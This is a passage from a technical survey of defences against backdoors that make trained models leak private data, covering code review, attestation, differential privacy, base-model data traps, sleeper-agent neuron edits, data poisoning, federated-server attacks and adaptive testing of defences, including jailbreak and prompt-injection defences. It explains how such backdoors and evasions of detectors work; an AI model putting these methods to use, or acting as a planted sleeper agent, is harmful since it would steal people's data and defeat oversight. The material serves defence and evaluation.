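Luzon and colleagues claim in their 2026 abstract that participants can easily miss the change to the code, but they call for code inspection in the slides for their talk. The two statements are compatible if the first describes what participants do now and the second what they should do. The claim is convincing for a hospital that only runs the code and checks the model's accuracy. It is less convincing for a hospital that compares each version with the last approved one, because the comparison shows exactly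 which lines changed, and a small change leaves few to read. Neither the abstract nor the slides report a test with human reviewers.

Some kinds of training code would be harder to review. Code that trains a model to remove noise from scans may legitimately compare the model's outputs with pixels. Programmers training language models routinely mix extra examples into each batch. An attacker can also spread the logic over several files, as GradLock does by using the data-loading module. Many customers couldn't review the code at all. Chen and Pattabiraman note that people with sensitive data and no expertise in machine learning can now train good models with someone else's code.

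Participants in federated learning could refuse to run the server's code, so they would not need to review it. A group of hospitals, for example, could agree on one open-source training program, have an expert review it, and accept only model parameters and a short list of settings from the server. A compromised server could then no longer change the loss. This would slow development, because all the hospitals would have to approve every bug fix or new training method.

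### Signed packages and attested runs

Training code also depends on many packages that other people maintain. A digital signature shows who published a package and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the package is harmless. In the federated attack, the server itself supplies the malicious code, so the code's signature would be genuine.

A signature also fails when an attacker takes over the publisher's account. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a worm that poisoned 32 packages under Red Hat's name in June 2026. The attackers had hijacked the credentials that Red Hat's automated system used for publishing, so the malicious packages carried valid signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built. In November, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two malicious releases of an official Microsoft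 package on PyPI, the main repository of Python software. The releases stole cloud login credentials as soon as Python started.

Neither attack planted a memory backdoor, but a package that runs when Python starts could also alter the training library. A reviewer who read only the training script would not see the change.

A company can protect itself against malicious updates by pinning its packages, which means recording a cryptographic hash of each approved version and refusing to install anything else. Pinning doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. It also delays security fixes, because someone has to approve each one.

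An owner can check that a training run used the approved code by repeating it on a second system with the same data and random numbers, then comparing the weights. This would expose a compromised runtime like the one Rahaman and colleagues built, if the second system is clean. The repeat doubles the computation, and exact agreement is hard to achieve because graphics processors often add numbers in a varying order, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Forcing a fixed order slows training.

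Attestation avoids the second run. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load into a protected area and sign the result. The owner releases the key that decrypts the training data only if the hash matches the approved program, so an insider or cloud operator who swaps the code after approval can't decrypt the data. Attestation requires special hardware, and the hash has to cover every library as well as the training script.

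None of these checks stops an attacker who wrote the approved code. On a platform where researchers submit their own programs to train models on confidential medical images, a malicious program would pass the signature check, the repeat run and the attestation. The platform has to review submitted programs or limit users to its own training procedures.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to recognise malicious behaviour, because it limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

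Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. With ε = 1, changing one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small extra probability δ. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

The standard method is DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. At each training step, the program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record, which is the change in the parameters that this record calls for. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds them up, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B:

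g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The noise then hides most of what remains of any single record's contribution.

This protects records even if the loss function is malicious. Luzon and colleagues gave their reconstruction loss a weight of 100, but a larger weight only makes the gradient longer, and clipping cuts it back to length C.

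The guarantee fails if the code uses a record anywhere outside this step. The training log would still show ε = 1 if tampered code computed the private update correctly and then added a second one, without clipping or noise, that trained the model to reproduce the images.

A less obvious failure is miscounting the records. In the published attack on CIFAR-100, each stored photograph supplies one ordinary example and 27 triggers with their patches. If the program treats these as 28 unrelated records and reports ε = 1 for each, the guarantee for the photograph is only ε = 28, which allows its inclusion to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than a trillion.

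Differential privacy therefore stops someone who tampers with the training code only if the owner controls the clipping and the noise. The owner could clip and add noise in a separate trusted program, and let outside code use the data only through that program. Outsiders could still choose the loss, as long as the trusted program computes it from one record at a time and counts every use of each record.

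### What the limit means for a stolen record

The definition also limits how often an attacker can reconstruct a record. Suppose the attacker knows every other record and has k equally likely candidates for the last one. Changing the record can make a given guess at most e^ε times as likely, so on average the attacker picks the right candidate at most e^ε times as often as any one of the k − 1 wrong ones. The chance of success is therefore at most

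e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) + δ

The table gives this limit for δ = one in a million.

| Secret | Candidates | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 2 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 23% |
| Random 16-digit number | 10¹⁶ | almost 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Long secrets are safe even with a loose limit (a large ε), and the remaining risk comes almost entirely from δ. If an attacker targeted 10,000 random 16-digit numbers, the expected number recovered would be at most 0.01. That would defeat a memory backdoor designed for bulk theft, but a diagnosis is meaningfully protected only if ε is small.

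For images, the limit that differential privacy puts on reconstruction depends on what counts as a copy. An attacker who has never seen the model can draw a typical handwritten 7, and differential privacy doesn't prevent the model from learning what a typical 7 looks like. It limits how much the model helps the attacker reconstruct one particular person's 7. The limit weakens if the same person appears in several records. If the guarantee for each scan is ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with ten scans is only ε = 10.

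### What the noise costs

Large models need a lot of noise because DP-SGD adds it to every parameter. The vision transformer that Luzon and colleagues attacked has 21.3 million parameters, and they trained it on batches of 128 photographs. With σ = 1, the noise in the averaged update has a length of about

σC · √21,300,000 / 128 ≈ 36C

The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, so the noise is at least 36 times as long. The noise partly cancels out over many steps, while useful gradients tend to add up. An owner can also reduce the noise with larger batches, and at about 4,600 photographs per batch it would be no longer than C. But larger batches take more computing power. They also use a larger share of a small dataset at each step, so the owner needs more noise for the same ε.

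Zhang and colleagues measured a steep loss of accuracy on mathematics problems, but their model was weak to begin with, so the result is not a reliable estimate of the loss with a stronger model or a larger dataset. For a hospital with a few thousand scans, the loss of accuracy could still be the strongest argument against differential privacy.

### Base models that trap data

Clean training code doesn't protect an owner who starts from a malicious base model. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a publisher who trains the model to repeat later queries. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited the weights directly so that ordinary fine-tuning writes individual records into them.

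Their "data trap" is a unit that computes h = ReLU(w · x + b), where x is the input and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The attacker chooses w and b so that very few inputs activate the unit. When one does, ordinary training changes the weights to

w′ = w − η · g · x and b′ = b − η · g

Here η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly the loss depends on h. The attacker knows the original values and can calculate

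(w′ − w) / (b′ − b) = x

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and η · g is 10. The weights then change by −2, −5 and −9, and b changes by −10. Dividing each weight's change by the change in b gives the input.

If a unit stayed active after storing a record, later records would overwrite that record. Feng and Tramèr therefore connected the unit to the model's output through a very large weight, so an input that activates the unit pushes the model towards an essentially random class. If that class is wrong, the correction is large enough to switch the unit off for the rest of training. With 10 classes, this works about nine times in ten.

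The share of inputs that activate each trap has to be larger than one divided by the number of records, or the trap may never catch anything. It also has to be much smaller than one divided by the batch size, or the trap will mix several records together. For 5,000 records and batches of 64, the share has to be more than 0.02% and much less than 1.6%. Because this range is wide, the attacker needs only a rough idea of the private data.

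Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of records from image and text transformers. The images were grey but recognisable, and some of the sentences were nearly perfect. In a simpler network, they recovered an image with fewer than 10,000 queries and no access to the weights. The attack is still less powerful than a memory backdoor, because the attacker can't choose which records the traps catch. It also reduced the models' accuracy and sometimes ruined the fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr tested only fine-tuning that changes all the weights, not LoRA.

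Differential privacy limits this attack too, because the records reach the weights only through their gradients. But many developers choose a large ε because they assume that real attackers learn much less than the mathematical limit allows, and a malicious base model can make that assumption false. Feng and Tramèr built an image classifier in which only one target record activates a particular unit. The record's whole clipped gradient then goes into that unit's weights, where it stands out best against the noise. By comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, an attacker could detect whether the record was in the data almost as reliably as the limit permits. Feng and Tramèr conclude that values of ε above 8, which a production system has used, are unsafe if the owner doesn't trust the base model.

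### Tracing where a base model came from

The simplest protection is to check that the downloaded model is the one its publisher released. Another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), studies tampered base models that reveal whether a record was in the fine-tuning data. It recommends that publishers provide checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum takes almost no effort and exposes a modified copy uploaded under a trusted name. It doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker or if someone altered the model before the checksum was computed.

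Microsoft published two warnings about this supply chain in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, 2026) presents an attack called Lazarus, which turns a model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Advanced AI agents could find the unusual edits.

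Reliable detection requires the original weights, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanted neurons appear as large changes to a few groups of weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

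The comparison should work well against data traps, because Feng and Tramèr also made large edits to particular parts of existing models. It is much less promising for a memory backdoor, which an attacker plants by training, because this training probably changes the weights as broadly as legitimate fine-tuning does. And if the publisher built the backdoor into the first release, there is no clean original to compare with.

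### Screening the training data

Screening is aimed at attackers who poison data. Removing duplicates doesn't stop a tampered library, but searching for them has a better chance against someone who edits the stored dataset. Each example the attacker plants pairs a trigger with a private record, so the record appears twice, once in its normal place and once as the answer to the trigger. An owner could search for answers that repeat another record, but the search would also flag standard paragraphs and miss copies that the attacker had encoded.

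Poisoned examples don't always look suspicious, and testing them separately can miss their effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning and added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

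Clarke and colleagues ruled out the longer training as the cause, since training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. They think this is because the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model links German to the task and doesn't use it in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or any hidden influence from German, so the model learns to link German to the name instead.

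Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier misclassified 9.8% of patched test images of those four digits as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

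A company that tests each supplier's data separately could therefore approve a file that creates a backdoor only when combined with the other data. To catch this, it has to test a model trained on the full mixture, then retrain and retest whenever the mixture changes. Repeated training is expensive, and the test still has to include the trigger. Clarke and colleagues didn't study stored records, so nobody knows whether clean data also strengthens a memory backdoor.

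### Federated learning with a malicious server

The federated attack depends on the server reading individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospital A wants to change a parameter by 5 and hospital B by 3, and their secret number is 40. A sends 45 and B sends −37. The server can calculate the total, 8, but not the separate changes.

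This helps only if the other participants are genuine. If the server controls B, it can use B's change of 3 to work out that A's was 5. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because the server can add nine fake participants to make a group of ten. The server could also supply training code that makes the other participants send empty updates, or that leaves out the secret numbers. Hospitals therefore need to verify one another's identities without relying on the server, and to get their software from another source. The server then sees only an average of many models, in which one hospital's stored images would probably be badly blurred.

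Secure aggregation also doesn't prove that the server added up the updates correctly. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) point out that a malicious server can silently omit or change some updates. Participants can demand a cryptographic proof, but the resources that existing methods need rise steeply with the size of the model.

Qin and colleagues propose a faster audit that uses a harmless backdoor. In each round, one participant, whose identity the server doesn't know, trains its update so that the shared model will give a chosen label to images with a small coloured patch. If the new model doesn't give that label, the server probably left out or altered the update. Later training erases the backdoor. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the audit was more than 1,000 times faster than the cryptographic methods. It had a 99.99% probability of detecting a server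 that omitted updates for 100 rounds.

If the server omits one of ten participants per round, and one of the ten runs the audit, the chance of detection is at most

1 − (1 − 1/10)^k

after k rounds. That is 10% after one round, 65% after ten and 99% after 44. The server can steal many records before anyone notices. It could also avoid this audit completely by reading an update and then including it in the average. The shared model might lose some accuracy, but no update would be missing. The audit therefore protects the shared model much better than it protects the private data.

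A participant can get a stronger guarantee by applying differential privacy with its own software before it sends anything. The guarantee then holds whatever the server does with the update, although it weakens with every round. If each of ten rounds has ε = 1, simply adding them gives a total of at most ε = 10. Noise that protects each record doesn't necessarily stop attacks on the model's behaviour. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, 2026) finds that countermeasures against backdoor attacks on differentially private federated learning significantly reduce the model's usefulness.

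### A proof that users' data stays separate

Researchers have produced a proof of safety against one kind of data theft. Services often process several users' requests together in a batch because this uses the hardware more efficiently. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can change a model's architecture can use the batch to steal data. When the attacker's request begins with a trigger, a few added operations copy another user's answer into the attacker's. This works every time because the operations only move data from one place to another.

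The defence examines the model's graph, the complete list of its operations and the connections between them. It numbers the users and records, for each value, the lowest and highest numbered users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1). If an operation combines it with a value from user 2, the result has the label (1, 2), which means the two users' data may have mixed. If every output depends only on the user who should receive it, the model can't leak data between users in the batch.

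Küchler and colleagues examined 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. They proved that 361 were safe and found possible leaks in 269. Those leaks were accidental and came from a compression step that calculates the smallest and largest values across the whole batch. They reached neither conclusion for the other 1,050 files. The method requires fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes.

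Each proof covers only the input size the researchers examined, so an owner has to check every size in use. It also depends on the server software and compiler working correctly, and it doesn't cover indirect leaks such as differences in response time. Within those limits, it holds for any trigger, including one that nobody could find.

The proof doesn't cover a memory backdoor, because of how the method labels weights. The weights are the same for all users, so they get a neutral label, (+∞, −∞). Combining this with (1, 1) gives

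(min(1, +∞), max(1, −∞)) = (1, 1)

If user 1 sends a trigger and the model returns a patient's scan stored in its weights, the scan is labeled (1, 1) and the model passes. The proof is still correct, because the scan didn't come from another user in the batch.

Labelling the weights with the training records that influenced them wouldn't solve this. After ordinary training, almost every weight depends on almost every record, so the method would flag all trained models, including clean ones. A graph of these dependencies shows which values can influence which others, but a defender also needs to know how much of each record the weights contain.

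An owner could instead apply this kind of analysis to the training program and prove that records can reach the weights only through the clipping and noise of differential privacy. That would rule out the hidden second update that tampered code could add. Küchler and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other stages, such as compilation and deployment, but training programs would be harder to analyse because they can branch, load other code and change their behaviour while they run. The proofs rely on the simple, fixed structure of a model's graph, so the owner would probably have to write the training procedure in a much more restricted form.

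## How should a defence be tested before it is trusted?

Few defences come with a proof, so owners must mostly rely on test results. A test only measures how a defence performs against the attacks included, whose designers often knew nothing about the defence. For example, an owner who tested the input check of Luzon and colleagues only on their overt trigger would think it was perfect, even though it hardly detects the hidden one. Similarly, *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that STRIP, the older entropy-based defence, works against standard attacks, but that attackers who know about it can shift the entropy of triggered inputs until it resembles that of harmless ones.

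### The record of adaptive testing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after a defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. The longest record of such attacks concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

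Hardly any researchers tested their defences adaptively in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, using only well-known techniques. Almost all the designers had run their own adaptive tests, but they had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this with a tool that searches for them. Across 24 defences, the tool did clearly better than the best existing automatic test on 10 and at least about as well on the rest. Such a tool is a useful minimum test, though a person may still find a stronger attack.

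The same has happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 defences designed to stop jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its developer's rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences based on careful prompting, they succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

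Privacy defences can fail in the same way. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attacks that use a language model's vocabulary to infer what was in the training data. Removing telltale tokens cut the AUC of the original attack to 0.548, close to guessing, but an adapted attack reached 0.694.

Someone planting a memory backdoor has to choose the triggers and the form of the answers before training ends, whereas someone writing jailbreaks can keep trying after the defence is in place. An owner who later adds a check the attacker didn't expect therefore has an advantage. But that advantage is gone by the next model if the check is published or widely used, so a test should assume that the attacker knew about it.

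### What BackFed found

Test results can also be wrong because of bugs or unusually favourable conditions. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts 14 attacks and 17 defences for federated learning into one framework and compares many of them under common conditions. In its experiments, dishonest participants plant ordinary backdoors and the server is honest, the reverse of the federated attack by Luzon and colleagues. Its figures therefore don't carry over to memory backdoors, but tests of memory backdoors could easily contain the same mistakes.

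Several of the mistakes made attacks look stronger than they were. The official code for the A3FL attack allowed altered images to contain values from −2 to 2, although valid values lie between 0 and 1. After Dao and colleagues fixed this, the attack became much less effective. The code for another attack, 3DFed, implemented a defence incorrectly, which made it much worse at detecting malicious updates. Neurotoxin, a third attack, trained and tested its backdoor on the same data.

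One published finding, that a trigger works better when each attacker plants only a fragment of it, reversed under more realistic conditions. When Dao and colleagues let the server choose participants at random, the divided trigger succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary one. The divided trigger did better when all the attackers took part in the same rounds, as in the original experiment.

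Detectors also performed very differently across datasets. The table gives the range over five attacks. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

| Detector | Malicious updates caught, CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates caught, FEMNIST | False alarms in rounds without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 7–36% | 1–79% | 39.3% |
| DeepSight | 1–17% | 31–94% | 25.6% |
| RFLBAT | 35–38% | 1–32% | 7.7% |
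| MKrum | 82–85% | 0.2–37% | 0% |
| Indicator | 67–100% | 24–43% | 99.1% |
| FLDetector | 20% | 21% | 5% |

MKrum looks best on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. Its lack of false alarms is weak evidence that it works, because in a round without attackers that number was zero, so it flagged nothing. Indicator caught many of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged almost every honest one.

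Even a high detection rate may not prevent harm. Against IBA, an attack with an optimised trigger, the defence MKrum removed 82% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor still worked every time. The IBA trigger could also fool an unpoisoned model on up to 60% of test images. Without a clean model for comparison, a tester would have attributed all of the trigger's success to the backdoor.

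### Measuring what leaks

A memory backdoor does harm by leaking private data. In their survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, Wen and colleagues propose rules for measuring the leak. The tester first states what the attacker knows about the data and what access they have to the model. The attacker must then return exactly as many records as the target set contains. They may generate more and keep the best, but they can't use the real records to choose. Otherwise, an attacker could generate every possible picture, pick out the matches and claim to have stolen the dataset.

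If R is the set of returned records and T the target set, the tester finds the nearest real record n(x) for each returned record x and calculates

distance = (1/|R|) Σ d(x, n(x))

coverage = (number of different records among the n(x)) / |T|

The distance d can be the mean squared error, for example. A reconstruction is exact if d is zero, and approximate if d is below a stated limit. An attacker who returns one patient's scan 100 times for a target set of 100 patients gets a distance of zero but a coverage of only 1%.

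SSIM and coverage can each be misleading when reported alone. Wen and colleagues tested an attack called DeepDream on models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs of faces. As the training set grew, the average SSIM rose from 0.079 to 0.346, but coverage fell from 100% to 6.8%. The 100% coverage came from images that barely resembled the originals. None of the ten attacks they tested achieved an exact reconstruction.

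Measuring coverage would also identify the overfull MNIST models that returned typical digits. If a model was trained to memorise 60,000 digits but returned only ten averages, its coverage would be at most 0.02%.

The index of a memory backdoor allows a stricter test because each trigger belongs to one record. The tester can check whether the model's answer is closer to that record than to any other in the dataset. A copy of the matching patient's scan would pass, while an average scan would usually fail.

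Short secrets need a different measure, such as the number of bits by which the model improves the attacker's guess:

leak = log₂(chance of guessing correctly with the model / chance without it)

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a PIN, and querying the model raises it to 1 in 10. The model has then leaked log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 of the PIN's roughly 13.3 bits. The tester should report the total leak and the leak per query, including failed and blocked queries in the count. A defence that returns only class labels mainly lowers the leak per query, while differential privacy limits the total.

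### A protocol for memory backdoors

The tester should first write down what the attacker controls during training, what they know about the defence, and whether they will later have the weights, the logits or only the final answers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is a good example. Its adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights, and gets up to ten rounds of queries. For a memory backdoor, the description of the attacker should also cover the number of accounts. A fixed budget makes results comparable, but a defence that survives ten rounds may fail if the attacker gets more. Nasr and colleagues therefore give the attacker ample computing power and don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

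Before turning on the defence, the tester should confirm that the backdoor works and that the model still does its main task. The hidden trigger on VGG-16 would fail this test because it produced useless copies.

The tester then lists what the defence assumes and includes at least one backdoor that violates each assumption. For fine-tuning before export, this would include the adaptations that Thellier and colleagues warned about. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends trying many attacks and counting the best result for each item. Suppose two ways of querying the same model each recover 60 of 100 records, with 30 in common. The attacker can use both and get 90 records, so the tester should report 90. If different trigger designs require separately trained models, they need separate scores, because the attacker has to commit to one. The tester should then report the score for the most successful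 design rather than the average.

Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate, such as one in 1,000 honest queries, which a 2.5σ limit doesn't guarantee. The tester should set the limit on one set of honest queries and check it on another. If n honest queries cause no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 honest queries without a single false alarm. For a detector that examines whole models, showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean models.

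Many published tests fall well short of this. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, while 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10. It also tested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the models accurate. On CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced the average accuracy of models with no backdoor to 12.6%, while the best defence left it at 82.4%. The experiments used each defence's default settings, so some defences might do better after tuning, but an owner who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tune a defence to it.

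The results also depended on the architecture. One defence cut the attacks' success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. Vision transformers also stored by far the most photographs in the experiments by Luzon and colleagues. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same experiment ten times, the attacks' success rates varied widely for more than half of the defences. A test of a memory backdoor defence therefore needs several architectures and several training runs on each. It also needs larger language models than the one Luzon and colleagues attacked, since Zhang and colleagues extracted private queries from a model about 40 times as large.

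The clean models in a test should include difficult ones, such as models that have memorised some records by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Teams submitted detectors, which the organisers ran on models the teams had never seen. Some clean models had natural weaknesses that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Methods that worked for images often failed for text. Only 194 of the models were in the large language model datasets, one of which had just 12 test models. If half of those 12 were clean, a detector that flagged none of the clean ones could still have a false-alarm rate of 39%.

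### Combining two checks

Suppose an owner uses two checks that each miss 10% of attacks. If the checks fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks get past both. But failures are rarely independent when some attacks are harder to detect than others. In the following example, 90% of the test attacks use an overt design and 10% use a covert one.

| Design | Share of the test | First check misses | Second check misses | Both miss |
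|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Covert | 10% | 91% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |

The two checks fail independently within each attack design, but together they miss 8.3% of all attacks, rather than the 1% expected if they failed independently across all attacks. A real attacker would choose the covert design every time and get past both checks 82.8% of the time.

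The two entropy checks for image classifiers could fail together, because a backdoor that used natural photographs as triggers and ordinary class labels as answers would pass both.

Adding a check also adds false alarms. If two checks each flag 1% of honest queries, together they flag up to 2%. To get back to 1%, the owner has to make at least one of them less sensitive, and it will then miss more attacks.

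*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that combining checks still helps if they work by different mechanisms, because an attacker has to evade all of them at once. Reese and colleagues also recommend several layers of defence. Yet *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for language models that look up documents, in which an attacker can defeat one layer by reading its published specification. Combining defences can also do harm. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

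An owner should test the defences together against each backdoor design, and choose checks that don't share an assumption. For example, an entropy check relies on stolen data looking unusual, whereas returning only class labels and limiting queries reduces the leak whatever the data looks like.
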